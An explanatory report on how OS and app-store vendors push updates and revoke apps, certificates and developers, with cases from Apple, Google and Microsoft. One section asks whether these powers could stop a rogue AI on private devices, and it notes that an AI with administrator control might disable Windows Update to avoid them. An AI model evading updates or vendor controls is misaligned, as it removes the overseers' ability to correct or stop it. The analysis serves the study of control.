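# Remote update and revocation powers of operating system and app store vendors

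## What a vendor controls after a device is sold

Remote update and revocation powers are the technical means for the company behind an operating system or app store to change, block or delete software on devices that other people own. An operating system is the software that runs a device's hardware and starts every other program on it. Apple makes the operating systems for iPhones and Macs, Microsoft makes Windows, and Google leads the development of Android, which many manufacturers put on their phones. All three also run app stores.

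Vendors keep sending software to phones and computers for years after selling them. They do this through an update channel, which consists of the vendor's servers, the keys it uses to sign software, and the programs on the device that download and install updates. Vendors use the channel mainly to fix security flaws and add features, but they can also use it to instruct a device to stop running a particular program or to remove it, even if the owner hasn't asked for this.

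### How a device decides what to trust

A device uses code signing to check where a program came from, because it can't reliably tell whether the program is malicious. The signer uses a secret key, a very long number, to compute a signature for one exact piece of software. Any device can check that signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the software has changed, and in practice nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. Certificates extend the scheme to outside developers. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular person or company. Each check relies on a key that an earlier check approved, so the checks have to start from a key or certificate built into the device, called the trust anchor.

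The checks that decide whether an iPhone app can run begin when the owner switches the phone on. The processor first executes code from the Boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, this code contains the public key of Apple's root certificate authority and uses it to verify that Apple signed the bootloader, iBoot, before letting it load. iBoot then verifies and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. (iPhones with an A9 or earlier processor have one more bootloader in the sequence.) If any check fails, startup stops, and the owner has to connect the phone to a computer by cable and restore it to factory settings.

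Once the kernel is running, it controls which apps may run and requires all executable code to be signed with an Apple-issued certificate. The developer of the weather app therefore has to join Apple's developer program. Apple verifies the developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate, according to its *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. The developer then signs the app and submits it to the App Store, where it has to pass automated and human review, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. In most of the world, an ordinary owner can get the app only from the store; Apple names the European Union as the exception.

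When the owner opens an app, the phone checks the signatures of the code libraries that the app links to. Each library must either come with the system or carry the developer's ten-character team identifier. While the app runs, the phone also checks the signature on each page of code as it loads into memory. These checks make it hard for a developer to get one program through review and run a different one later.

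All this establishes who is responsible for the weather app and that nobody has altered it, but not what the app does with the owner's contacts. Reviewers are supposed to find that out, but they sometimes miss things, so vendors also want powers that work after installation. Apple has tighter control over apps that a business writes for its own staff, which never pass through the public store. The first time someone opens one of these apps, the phone needs confirmation from Apple that the app may run, and without it the app does not start.

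Android phones have a similar startup sequence, but the trusted source of the software is usually the device's manufacturer, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*. The sequence is a chain of checks from a hardware-protected starting point through the bootloader to the system software. It also includes rollback protection, which stops the device from returning to an older, vulnerable version of its software. Google controls individual apps mainly through its store and the accompanying services, which some Android devices lack.

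The Mac shows how much a vendor's control depends on its choice of policy. Its Gatekeeper feature checks that a downloaded app comes from an identified developer, that nobody has altered it, and that Apple has notarized it, meaning that Apple's automated scan found no known malicious content. But Apple's *Mac app security enhancements* also says that owners can override Gatekeeper and open any software they like, unless an employer's management service prevents it. Apple's *Intro to app security for macOS* says that Mac users are free to run "completely unsigned and untrusted code". The weather app's developer could therefore skip Apple's certificate and still reach Mac users willing to click past the warnings, but could not reach iPhone users this way.

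### Four powers

Suppose the weather app passes review, is installed on a million phones, and then turns out to copy its users' contacts to a stranger's server. The vendor can respond in four ways, which differ in what happens to the million installed copies.

Withdrawing an app from the store stops new downloads, but installed copies keep working. Stores routinely withdraw apps and decline to list others. Google reported in its review of 2025 that it had kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of its Play store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

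A vendor can also block the app from running by revoking the developer's certificate or adding the app to a blocklist. The app stays on the device but no longer opens. This is milder than deletion in one respect, because the app will work again if the vendor lifts the block.

A vendor can remotely delete an app from users' phones. Security engineers call deleting or disabling harmful software that is already installed remediation. On the Mac, remediation is the last of Apple's three layers of defense. Apple tries first to keep malware from ever launching, then to block it wherever it has appeared, and finally to clean up machines on which it has run.

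Finally, the vendor can change the operating system itself. An update can fix the flaw that the weather app exploited, or remove a function that all apps of its kind depend on. This is the least targeted of the four powers, since it changes the device for every program and every user. It is also the most general, because a vendor that can replace the operating system can add a blocking or deleting mechanism that the device lacked when it was sold.

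A vendor withdraws an app from its store by making a change on its own servers, so it can be sure the withdrawal has worked. Its other powers take effect only on a device that contacts those servers and still runs the software that carries out the vendor's instructions.

### How many devices

The companies publish round numbers for their installed bases but do not all count the same thing. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, without separating phones, computers and other products.

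On 28 January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that Windows 11 had reached one billion users, up more than 45 percent in a year, according to the call transcript from Microsoft (2026). Heise's *Windows 11 reaches one billion users 150 days earlier than Windows 10* pointed out that Nadella had not said whether he meant daily users, and that Microsoft's equivalent announcement for Windows 10, in March 2020, had counted devices rather than users. The German news site also cited estimates from the market researcher Statcounter for January 2026, which put Windows 11 on 62 percent of Windows systems and Windows 10 on 36 percent. Microsoft has ended ordinary support for Windows 10, which now receives security updates only under an extended support scheme.

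Google's latest official count of active Android devices, published in *The Android Show* (2025) in May 2025, is more than 3 billion in over 190 countries. Android Central's *Google announces that Android has over 3 billion active devices* (2021) reported the same total in May 2021, up from 2.5 billion in 2019, and noted that it included televisions and cars as well as phones and tablets. Google's *The Android Show* (2026) gave no newer count and referred only to "billions of people".

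Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, has a feature that automatically blocks the installation of certain risky apps from the web. Google said the feature covered more than 2.8 billion Android devices in 185 markets, a narrower number that may be a better guide to what Google can act on. The three vendors' totals can't be added together to get a number of people, because many people own both a Windows PC and a phone, and Microsoft's billion is not a count of devices.

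### How the public learned of these powers

The first of these powers became news in August 2008, a month after Apple opened its App Store. iPhone owners had downloaded 10 million apps in the store's first three days. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed that the company could remotely act against a malicious app on a customer's phone. Fortune's *Steve Jobs 60 million iPhone apps downloaded* (2008) quotes him as saying, "We would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull."

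Press accounts differed on how Apple's iPhone "kill switch" worked. IT Pro's *iPhone has hidden 'kill switch'* described a web address in version 2 of the phone's software that the phone periodically checked for a list of banned apps to disable; the list was empty at the time. Fortune supposed that Apple would remove the app when the owner synchronized the phone. The NZ Herald reported that it was unclear whether Jobs had been talking about a blacklist that Jonathan Zdziarski had discovered. Disabling an app is different from removing it, and these accounts leave it uncertain which Apple could do in 2008.

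Google's first remote deletion, in June 2010, is much better documented, because Jon Oberheide, the security researcher whose app was deleted, wrote about it. He had put an app in Google's store, then called Android Market, that claimed to be a preview of a forthcoming *Twilight* film. According to *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010), the app regularly contacted his server for new code to run. He sent it nothing harmful, but wanted to show that an attacker could attract users with an innocent-looking app and send harmful code later. About 200 people downloaded it in the first day. After he presented the work at a conference and *Forbes* covered it, Google asked him to withdraw his apps from the store, and he agreed. Later that day he got a notification on his phone that Google had removed the app.

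Rich Cannings, Google's Android security lead, explained the removal in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (2010). He wrote that neither of the two apps was designed for malicious use or had access to private data, and that most users had already uninstalled them. Google deleted the remaining copies "to complete the cleanup". Cannings presented the feature as a tool for emergencies, but by his own description this was not one. He did not mention that the *Twilight* app could fetch and run new code. That ability is the best argument for what Google did, because such an app can be harmless one day and dangerous the next. Oberheide had assumed that Google used the feature often, but learned from Cannings that this was apparently the first time.

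The mechanism also differed from the one IT Pro had described on the iPhone. An Android phone of 2010 kept a permanent connection open to Google's servers, and Google could use it to send a removal message at any moment, without waiting for the phone to check a list. When a user chose an app in the store, Google's servers used the same connection to tell the phone to download and install it. Oberheide approved of remote deletion on balance and worried more about remote installation.

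Within a year, Google used these powers against a real attack. In March 2011 it removed a group of malicious apps from the store, suspended the developer accounts behind them, remotely deleted the installed copies and pushed out a security update, according to Fortune's *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps* (2011). Google believed the attackers had collected only device identifiers and Android version numbers, but the flaws they used could have exposed other data, and deleting the apps could not recover any data already taken.

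### The question of AI on private machines

In all of these cases the target was an ordinary app. It is harder to judge whether the same powers could stop an AI system. Developers publish the parameters of some AI models, known as open-weight models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and vendors are encouraging people to run AI on their own machines. According to the transcript from Microsoft (2026), Nadella told investors in July 2026 that the company wanted Windows to be "the best place to run secure edge AI", meaning AI that works on the device itself. A rogue AI is one acting outside the control of its developers and users. Whether Apple, Google and Microsoft could stop one running on many privately owned computers, as the operator of a data center could stop one on its own servers, depends on how their powers perform on five tests.

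- Reach: the share of the machines running the AI on which a vendor's instruction would arrive and take effect. An installed base of billions is little help if the AI sits on the machines outside it.
- Speed: the time from a vendor's decision to its effect on most of those machines, compared with the time the AI would need to move or copy itself.
- Precision: whether the vendor can hit the AI and spare everything else. Google could identify Oberheide's app by its store listing. An AI might use the same model files and supporting programs as thousands of law-abiding owners.
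- Resistance to evasion: whether the powers still work when the AI, or a person helping it, tries to defeat them. The 2010 deletion gives no evidence on this, because Oberheide cooperated.
- Safety from capture: whether someone other than the vendor could seize the powers and turn them against device owners. Oberheide raised this in 2010, when he warned that an intruder on Google's messaging servers might be able to install malicious apps on Android phones far and wide.

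## How operating system updates are pushed to devices

An operating system update that a vendor "pushes" usually stays on a server until a device fetches it. According to Apple, its devices initiate all connections with its update servers. A phone that is switched off, offline or out of storage does not install even an urgent update.

### One update from build to restart

Apple released iOS 27, the current iPhone operating system, on 14 September 2026. Before a release like this, Apple computes a measurement of each part of the new system, including the bootloader and the kernel. A measurement is a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Apple's servers hold a list of the measurements for the versions Apple currently allows people to install.

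Apple releases the finished update in a staged rollout, to a growing share of devices, so that faults appear before it reaches them all. According to Apple, at first only owners who check for the update in the phone's settings can download it, and phones set to update automatically get it later. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told a customer in an email reported by 9to5Mac (2022) that the gap was one to four weeks and that Apple used the time to collect feedback. A faulty update can do widespread damage if it isn't staged, as happened in July 2024 when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers and crashed millions of Windows computers.

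iPhone owners who opened their settings at first saw iOS 27 in a smaller section at the bottom of the screen, below a newer release of iOS 26. Apple kept it there for more than three weeks. It moved iOS 27 to the top on 8 October, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Pushing iPhone Users Still on iOS 26* (2026).

An iPhone checks for updates every 24 hours, after each restart, and whenever the owner opens the update settings. When it finds one, it downloads only the parts that have changed. A Mac on the same network can keep a copy for other devices to share, but each device must still contact Apple before installing the update.

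Apple authorizes every installation separately. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the phone sends an authorization server the measurements of the parts it is about to install, its processor's unique identification number, and a random number. The server compares the measurements with its list of permitted versions. If they match, it adds the processor's number, signs the result and sends it back. Nobody can use this approval on another phone, because the processor number would be wrong. An attacker also cannot record the approval and reuse it later, because the phone will have generated a new random number.

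An iPhone normally installs automatic updates overnight, while it is locked, charging and on Wi-Fi, according to Apple's *Install software updates for iPhone and iPad*. Software on the phone uses machine learning to pick a suitable time, and the battery must be at least 30 percent charged. The phone tries to reuse the passcode from the last time the owner unlocked it, but it may ask for the passcode again, in which case the update isn't installed until the owner enters it.

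During installation, the phone changes only the part of its storage that holds the operating system and does not open the owner's photos and messages. It then computes hashes of all the system data, hashes of those hashes, and so on up to a single value, which Apple calls the seal. Every time the phone starts, including the restart after installation, the bootloader checks that the seal matches the one Apple signed. Only then does it start the kernel.

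Rollback protection follows from the authorization step. When Apple finds a serious flaw in an old version of iOS, it removes that version from the permitted list, and nobody can install it after that, even from a saved copy. Apple can therefore veto any new installation of iOS. The veto doesn't cover systems that are already running, so a phone with iOS 26 will keep starting up with it for as long as its owner declines the update.

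Macs apply the same check only at their default setting, Full Security. Mac owners, unlike iPhone owners, can choose a lower setting, and some older Macs will then accept any version Apple has ever signed for them.

### Apple's patches between updates

A full update is a slow way to fix an urgent flaw because the device has to rebuild and reseal the whole system. Apple has therefore moved the Safari browser, its WebKit engine and some shared system libraries into sealed files called cryptexes, which can be patched separately. Apple calls these patches Background Security Improvements. They have been available since version 26.1 of its systems, released in November 2025, and are on by default. *How Tahoe 26.1 has enabled automatic security updates*, an article on Howard Oakley's Mac site The Eclectic Light Company, reports the new setting and points out that Apple left it out of its list of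 changes.

Apple first used the system publicly on 17 March 2026, to fix a flaw in WebKit that could have let a malicious web page read data from another site. According to TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026), the patch was available on its own only to devices already running the latest minor version, probably a small group. Everyone else had to install a full update that included it. The patch also required a restart, although Apple had designed the system to be less disruptive than an ordinary update.

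The March patch did not always arrive quickly. One TidBITS reader's iPhone installed it after two days. Another reader's iPad still hadn't installed it after 53 hours, although it was plugged in, online and set to install automatically, and another iPad reportedly took almost a week. These anecdotes come from people who follow Apple closely and comment when something goes wrong, so they can't establish a typical delay. They do show that even a small patch can take days to install when the device's owner has agreed to it in advance. Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* still listed only the March release in August 2026, so there was little other evidence for judging the system.

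The patches are also limited in what they can fix. The Eclectic Light Company judged that at most two of the six unscheduled updates Apple issued for macOS Sequoia during the year it was current could have been delivered as patches. The others changed files inside the sealed system and needed a full update. If an AI program exploited a flaw in the kernel, for example, Apple would have to issue a full update, which is slower.

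Both Apple and the owner can undo one of these patches. Each patch comes with an "antipatch" that restores the previous files. An owner who removes the latest patch also removes every other one since the last full update, and the device has to restart. Apple's security guide of January 2026 describes this option, although the Eclectic Light Company had concluded from Apple's early documentation that owners would not have it. An owner can also turn the feature off and wait for the same fixes in the next full update, according to Apple's *Background Security Improvements support*.

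Apple can withdraw its most recent patch from devices through the automatic update mechanism. It also publishes a list of apps that seem to crash more often after a patch. Devices regularly fetch this list and compare it with their own crash records. If a listed app has started crashing on a device, the device offers to remove the patches.

Apple had learned to plan for this from a patch it released in July 2023 under Rapid Security Responses, an earlier version of the scheme. The patch changed the version number that Safari sent to websites, so Facebook and Instagram stopped recognizing the browser and some users got the mobile versions of the sites. Apple pulled the patch, issued a corrected one within days, and then released no more Rapid Security Responses for two generations of its operating systems.

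An iPhone owner can turn off automatic updates and decline a new version of iOS indefinitely, so full updates are not strictly forced. Once the phone has installed one, the owner can go back only while Apple still authorizes the older version. Apple can also make refusing tiresome. One MacRumors reader complained of daily lock-screen prompts to install iOS 26, even after turning off automatic updates and downloads, and said that several relatives and friends had installed it by accident.

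### Parts of Android that update on their own

A new version of Android passes through more companies than a new version of iOS before it reaches a phone. Google releases the code, chip makers and phone manufacturers adapt it to their hardware, and the manufacturer signs and distributes the result. Mobile operators may also want to test it. When a manufacturer stops supporting a phone, the phone stops receiving full system updates, even if Google would prefer them to continue.

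Installing an update can be less disruptive on Android than on Apple devices. Many Android phones hold two copies of the operating system and write the update to the one not in use. The phone switches to the updated copy at the next restart and returns to the old one if the new one fails to start. Rollback protection doesn't block this fallback, because the phone records the oldest version it will accept and raises that minimum only after the new system has started successfully.

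Google has reduced its dependence on manufacturers by moving functions out of the main system into components it can update itself. The most important is Google Play services, a large background app on certified Android devices (those Google has approved to carry its store and services). Other apps rely on it for location, sign-in and notifications. Google updates it from its own servers, usually without the owner noticing, and turning off automatic app updates in the store doesn't reliably stop this.

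Since Android 10, which came out in 2019, Google has also distributed Play system updates. These replace parts of the operating system, such as the code that decodes video files or looks up internet addresses, and take effect when the phone restarts. They do not change the Android version number, so a phone can run a version of Android several years old and still have recent components from Google. The kernel and the software that drives the phone's chips mostly remain the manufacturer's responsibility.

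Android System SafetyCore is the best-known example of an app Google can install this way. In late 2024 and early 2025, many Android owners found it on their phones. They had not asked for it or been notified, and it had no home screen icon. Google had mentioned it in October 2024, when it announced that its Messages app would be able to detect nude images and blur them before the user saw them. SafetyCore supplies the machine-learning software that classifies the images. Google said the classification happens entirely on the phone, and only when an app requests it for a feature the user can control.

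Many phone owners suspected that Google was using SafetyCore to scan their photos. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, disputed this, saying the app did not report anything to Google or anyone else, though they regretted that Google had not published the app's code and models. Owners can uninstall or disable SafetyCore in the phone's settings, but some reported that it later came back.

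The way Google distributed SafetyCore matters for judging a vendor's power over AI, regardless of the software's purpose. Google put software that recognizes a category of content on many privately owned phones without releasing a new version of Android and without asking their owners. It could presumably distribute a detector for a particular AI program the same way. Google can also add the Android Developer Verifier, which checks who is behind an app from outside the store, to phones already in use.

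### Forced updates on Windows

Microsoft gives owners less say than Apple does. Its Windows 11 support page says "you can't stop updates entirely". Owners can pause updates for a limited period, but according to Microsoft, the PC must then install the latest ones before they can pause again. Owners can also choose when to restart and set "active hours" during which Windows won't restart automatically. Some updates don't install automatically on a metered connection, where the owner pays by the amount of data used.

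After an update is installed, Windows owners can open the update history and uninstall that particular update, which iPhone owners can't do with a full iOS update. Microsoft advises against uninstalling updates, and some can't be removed.

Most Windows Update deliveries are monthly packages of security fixes and small repairs. Updates to the list of known malware come separately and much more often. Windows Update also delivers new certificates for Secure Boot, which checks what software may start the PC. About once a year, Microsoft releases a feature update, a new version of Windows 11 with a name such as 25H2, for the second half of 2025. Microsoft supports each version for a limited time, and as that period nears its end, Windows Update automatically starts moving the PC to a newer version. According to Microsoft, it did this for PCs still on version 22H2, for which all support ended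 in October 2025.

In spring 2026 Microsoft began moving Home and Pro PCs from Windows 11 24H2 to 25H2, months before support for 24H2 was due to end on 13 October. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft to force updates to Windows 11 25H2* reported that owners could postpone the update for a while but could not opt out. Microsoft staged the rollout, using a machine-learning system to decide when each PC was ready. It had not explained what data or criteria the system used.

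One reader replied to the article that an owner could still disable Windows Update altogether, bypassing the ordinary settings. That takes some technical knowledge, and most people won't bother, but someone deliberately running a rogue AI on a PC would have a strong reason to, as would an AI that had gained administrator control of it. Forced updates are therefore much less effective against owners who are determined to avoid them.

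Microsoft can also reverse part of an update without uninstalling the whole package, using a feature called Known Issue Rollback that it introduced publicly in 2021. When Microsoft's programmers fix an ordinary bug, they leave the old code beside the new code, with a switch between them. If the fix causes problems, Microsoft changes a setting on its servers. PCs pick up the new setting when they next check in and return to the old code, in most cases after a restart. Microsoft usually tells owners of home PCs to allow up to 24 hours for the change to take effect.

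The method works only for changes that Microsoft prepared in this way. Microsoft doesn't use it for security fixes, because the old code would still contain the vulnerability. It also can't help a PC that fails to install the update, as happened on a large number of systems with a preview update in late March 2026. Microsoft withdrew that update and issued a replacement within days.

Known Issue Rollback is the closest thing to a remote switch in ordinary Windows servicing. It changes how software already on the PC behaves, using an instruction far smaller than an update. Microsoft can flip only the switches it has already built into its own code, so the mechanism would not work on another developer's AI program unless Microsoft had first distributed a component that could act against it.

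### Devices that an employer manages

On a computer or phone that belongs to a business or school, an administrator usually makes the choices described above. Through Apple's management system, administrators can hide a new version from users for up to 90 days, or require a particular version by a certain date. The 90-day delay does not formally apply to Background Security Improvements, but these patches apply only to the latest minor version of the system, so an administrator who delays that version also delays its patches. According to Apple, administrators can also force or forbid automatic installation of these patches, or stop users from removing them.

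On Android phones that a company fully manages, administrators can postpone system updates for 30 days, and can freeze them for longer during a busy season. Microsoft excluded managed PCs from the automatic move to 25H2 and lets organizations decide when those PCs get feature updates. Administrators of managed PCs also generally have to apply Known Issue Rollbacks themselves.

A company that manages its devices can therefore make a vendor's action slower or faster. If it tests every update for weeks, it will lag behind the average household. But in an emergency its administrators could make every device install a fix by the next morning, which Apple doesn't do to private owners. A vendor trying to act against an AI on business machines would need many IT departments to cooperate, at least for the measures they control.

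### How fast updates spread

The best public figures on update adoption are for iPhones. Apple counts the devices that made an App Store transaction on a single day, which leaves out phones that people rarely use. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) reported Apple's count for February 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) reported the June count and the equivalent for iOS 18 a year earlier. TelemetryDeck, an analytics company, measures use of the apps that include its software. Cult of Mac reported its figures for iOS 26, and Vaculík's *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (2026) reported those for iOS 27.

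| Version | Date of count | Time since release | Share of iPhones | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18 | 5 June 2025 | 262 days | 82% | App Store transactions | MacRumors |
| iOS 26 | January 2026 | about 4 months | 54.8% | TelemetryDeck | Cult of Mac |
| iOS 26 | 12 February 2026 | 150 days | 66% | App Store transactions | 9to5Mac |
| iOS 26 | 7 June 2026 | 265 days | 79% | App Store transactions | MacRumors |
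| iOS 27 | early November 2026 | about 7 weeks | about 36% | TelemetryDeck | Vaculík |
| iOS 27 | 3 December 2026 | 80 days | 60.7% | TelemetryDeck | Vaculík |

Figures from outside Apple can be unreliable. Statcounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, badly undercounted iOS 26 at first and blamed Apple for the error. After Statcounter corrected its method, its estimate rose to 52.6 percent, close to TelemetryDeck's.

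On TelemetryDeck's figures, iOS 27 spread further in 80 days than iOS 26 had in about four months. Apple's earlier promotion of iOS 27 is probably part of the reason. Apple made iOS 27 the main offer in the settings after 24 days, but had waited 78 days to do the same for iOS 26, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pushes iPhone Users Still on iOS 18 to Upgrade* (2025). Some owners had also held off on iOS 26 because they disliked its new look, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the earlier promotion.

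Adoption curves also flatten well short of 100 percent. Almost nine months after the release of iOS 26, 21 percent of all active iPhones, and 14 percent of those Apple had introduced in the previous four years, were not running it. The share of iPads on an older version was higher, at 32 percent. Some of these devices can't run the new version. Vaculík notes that the share of iPhones on iOS 15 stayed at 0.2 percent for a month, and expects that their owners will have to buy newer phones.

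New versions of Android spread much more slowly. In December 2025, almost six months after its release, Android 16 ran on fewer than one in ten devices that use the Play Store, according to Google's distribution chart. That share mainly reflects how quickly manufacturers adapt and distribute a new version. It is a poor guide to the components that Google updates itself, which may matter more for remote control.

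The slowest change on Windows has been the move from Windows 10 to Windows 11. Windows 10 still had a 36 percent share more than four years after Windows 11 came out. Many older PCs don't meet Windows 11's hardware requirements, and Microsoft can't fix that with an update.

These figures describe large yearly upgrades, which people have reasons to put off, so they probably understate how fast a vendor could deliver an urgent fix. Apple could skip the one to four weeks in which it holds back automatic installation, but it would risk spreading a fault to every phone at once. The other delays would be harder to avoid, because a phone may take a day to check in and must then be charging, connected and idle before it installs anything on its own. On this evidence, an emergency iOS update might reach many phones within a few days, but Apple would have no way to hurry owners who had turned off automatic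 updates.

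## How vendors revoke apps, developers and boot software

To withdraw trust from a certificate, a developer or a program, the vendor adds an entry to a list. A device that checks the list can usually act on the entry without downloading a system update or waiting until it is idle to install one.

How well revocation works depends on when the device checks the vendor's list and what it does if it gets no response. If the check "fails open", the device runs the software anyway, so anyone who can cut the connection can defeat the check. If it "fails closed", the device blocks the software. This is harder to get around, but a fault at the vendor can then stop people from using their own machines.

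### Apps on Macs and iPhones

To distribute a Mac app outside Apple's store, a developer signs it with a Developer ID certificate from Apple and uploads it for notarization. If the app passes, Apple issues a ticket for that exact version, which the developer usually attaches to the download. When a user first opens the app, Gatekeeper looks for the ticket. It can check an attached ticket offline, but otherwise it has to contact Apple's servers.

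Apple can later withdraw its approval in two ways. It can issue a revocation ticket for one version of an app, or it can revoke the developer's certificate, which affects everything the developer signed with it. Apple's security guide says Macs fetch new revocation tickets in the background, more often than they fetch malware scanner updates. Apple can also use the tickets against apps it never notarized. An offline Mac has only the tickets it fetched earlier.

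Revoking a certificate is the cruder method. In October 2020, many Mac owners with HP printers couldn't print, and macOS warned them that the printer software, which was harmless, would damage their computers. HP said it had unintentionally revoked the credentials of some older drivers, and it had to work with Apple to restore them.

When the owner opens an app, a Mac checks with an Apple server whether the app's certificate is still valid, and keeps the answer for a while. This check fails open, so a Mac with no internet connection opens the app anyway. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, the server still accepted connections but answered very slowly. Macs around the world waited for replies, and apps took minutes to open or seemed to freeze. Some owners found they could fix the problem by disconnecting from the internet.

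The failure also drew attention to the queries, which traveled unencrypted and identified the developer of the app. Apple said it had never combined this data with information about users or their devices. It promised to encrypt the queries, stop recording the IP addresses they came from, protect Macs better against server failures, and let owners opt out of the check.

In the best-known revocation on the iPhone, Apple punished Facebook for breaking its rules on enterprise certificates, which Apple issues for a company's internal apps. Facebook had used its certificate to give members of the public a "research" app that monitored their phone use. It paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to run the app. TechCrunch revealed this on 29 January 2019, and Apple revoked the certificate the next day.

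Facebook's internal apps depended on the same certificate as the research app, so employees also lost the test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and the apps they used to look up shuttle buses and lunch menus. Google had distributed a similar monitoring app, Screenwise Meter, in the same way. It apologized and disabled the app, but Apple revoked its certificate too, on 31 January, and Google's internal apps stopped working. Apple restored both companies' certificates by the end of that day. Their public apps kept working because they came through the App Store.

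Apple acted within about a day of the news and disabled apps already installed on people's phones. Some copies may have kept working longer than others. Apple's guidance for companies has said that a phone can keep the server's last response about a certificate for several days and doesn't treat a missing response as a revocation. Neither company tried to evade the order, since both needed Apple's goodwill to get their apps back.

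Attackers with nothing to lose can return under another name after a revocation. In August 2020 the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had mistakenly notarized copies of Shlayer, a program that installs unwanted advertising software. Apple revoked the certificates behind it on 28 August. Two days later, the same campaign was distributing new copies that Apple had notarized under a different developer's name.

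### Developers on Android

Google's Android developer verification scheme requires developers to prove their legal identity and register their apps before people can install them in the ordinary way on certified Android devices. The requirement also covers apps installed from outside the official store, known as sideloading. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, tying apps to a real person or company makes it much harder for an attacker to distribute another harmful app after Google takes down the first.

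A full account costs $25, and an organization also needs a business identification number from the data company Dun & Bradstreet. The developer then registers each app's package name, its internal identifier, and proves that they hold the key that signs the app. Google does not examine the app in this process. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares the scheme to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening.

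Android Authority's *We finally know how Android's new app verification rules will actually work* (2025) describes Google's design for the Android Developer Verifier, which checks apps on the phone. When someone installs an app for the first time, the Verifier checks whether Google has a record of that package name paired with that signing key. It keeps a list of popular apps on the phone and can approve those offline. For other apps it has to contact Google, unless the app store has supplied a signed token that verifies the app in advance. An offline phone may therefore refuse to install an obscure app, though Android Authority expected most users never to encounter this.

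If Google catches a developer distributing malware, it can also use the scheme to block new installations of all that developer's apps for an unspecified period. Google applies the rule even if someone else wrote the malware, because attackers often buy established accounts. This resembles Apple's revocation of a certificate, but Google's check takes place at installation, not each time the app opens. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) listed the appeals process among the questions Google still had to answer.

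Google began putting the Verifier on phones in June 2026. Android Authority's *Spotted the new Android Developer Verifier app* (2026) reported that it arrived silently, through the system updates that carry Google's other components, and that owners could not opt out. They could uninstall it, but it wasn't clear whether it would come back or whether removing it would stop the checks. Google can also reach phones running old versions of Android. Its FAQ gives Android 7 as the minimum, while its *Learn about Android developer verification* gives Android 8.

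Enforcement started on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It covers installations from seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store, and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, vivo and Transsion. For now, people in these countries can still install unregistered apps from other stores or directly from a website, as before. Forsythe (2026) told developers in *Android developer verification* that apps left unregistered after the September deadline faced removal from Google Play worldwide.

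When the requirement covers every source of apps, there will still be several ways to install unregistered ones. Google calls the main one the advanced flow. The owner turns on a setting in the phone's developer options, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone, and waits 24 hours. After confirming their identity again, they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google designed the delay to thwart scammers who talk victims through an installation over the phone. The restart cuts off the call, and the wait gives the victim time to think.

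Owners can avoid the wait by installing the app from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing government ID, but they can share their apps with only a limited number of devices, each of which they must authorize. Companies can install unregistered apps on phones they manage. Google doesn't run the checks on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, because the law forbids it to do business with developers there. The scheme doesn't apply to phones without Google's services, including those running LineageOS, an independent version of Android (Johnson 2026, *Developer Verification*).

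F-Droid, a repository of free and open-source apps, says Google's registration requirement would end its project. F-Droid compiles and signs many of its apps itself, and many of their developers use pseudonyms and don't want to give Google their legal names. F-Droid could also become the registered owner of software it didn't write. An app's developer and F-Droid may each distribute a version under the same package name but with different keys, and Google gives preference to the version with most of the known installations. If that is F-Droid's version, the developer would have to rename the original.

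The Keep Android Open campaign, supported by more than 70 organizations, objects that malware authors can register while dissidents and small developers often can't. It also argues that Google could tighten or abolish the advanced flow at any time, because the flow runs through Google Play services rather than Android itself. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a reader poll in which 82 percent called the advanced flow overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of a site about Android aren't typical phone owners.

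Google replies that sideloading is "fundamental to Android" and that registered developers can still distribute their apps however they like. It has said it won't publish developers' identities, but it has not promised to keep them from governments. It says it will handle official requests as it always has.

The advanced flow now lets owners opt out of Google's planned block on unregistered apps, so the campaign's website is no longer right that there is "no opt-out". The campaign has a stronger point about control, because Google updates Play services without asking owners and could change the terms of the opt-out on phones people already have. The Hacker News similarly wrote that Google's concessions answered the complaint that it was killing sideloading but left one company deciding whose apps install smoothly on nearly every Android device outside China.

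Google announced the next stage in November 2026. The worldwide rollout will start in January 2027 with the same seven stores and expand to every source of apps over several months, according to Simons (2026) in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. Google said developers had registered millions of apps, which together account for over 99 percent of Android installations. It had also raised the device limit on hobbyist accounts from 20 to 50, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

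Google does not appear to have published how many installations the checks have blocked, or whether scams have declined in the four countries. The 99 percent figure shows that few people will notice the change, but little about attackers, who may have moved to sources that Google doesn't check yet or registered with false papers. Google says it has trained staff and undisclosed techniques to catch false identities, but two months is too short to judge them.

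The scheme has a limited effect on apps that people have already installed. Google says on its help page that apps from unverified developers will be "unavailable for new installation", and nothing in its published rules suggests that the Verifier disables existing copies. However, users can't update an unregistered app without the advanced flow or Android Debug Bridge. The old copy keeps running and may gradually become unsafe as its flaws go unfixed. To stop harmful apps already on a phone, Google relies on Play Protect, which can disable or delete them.

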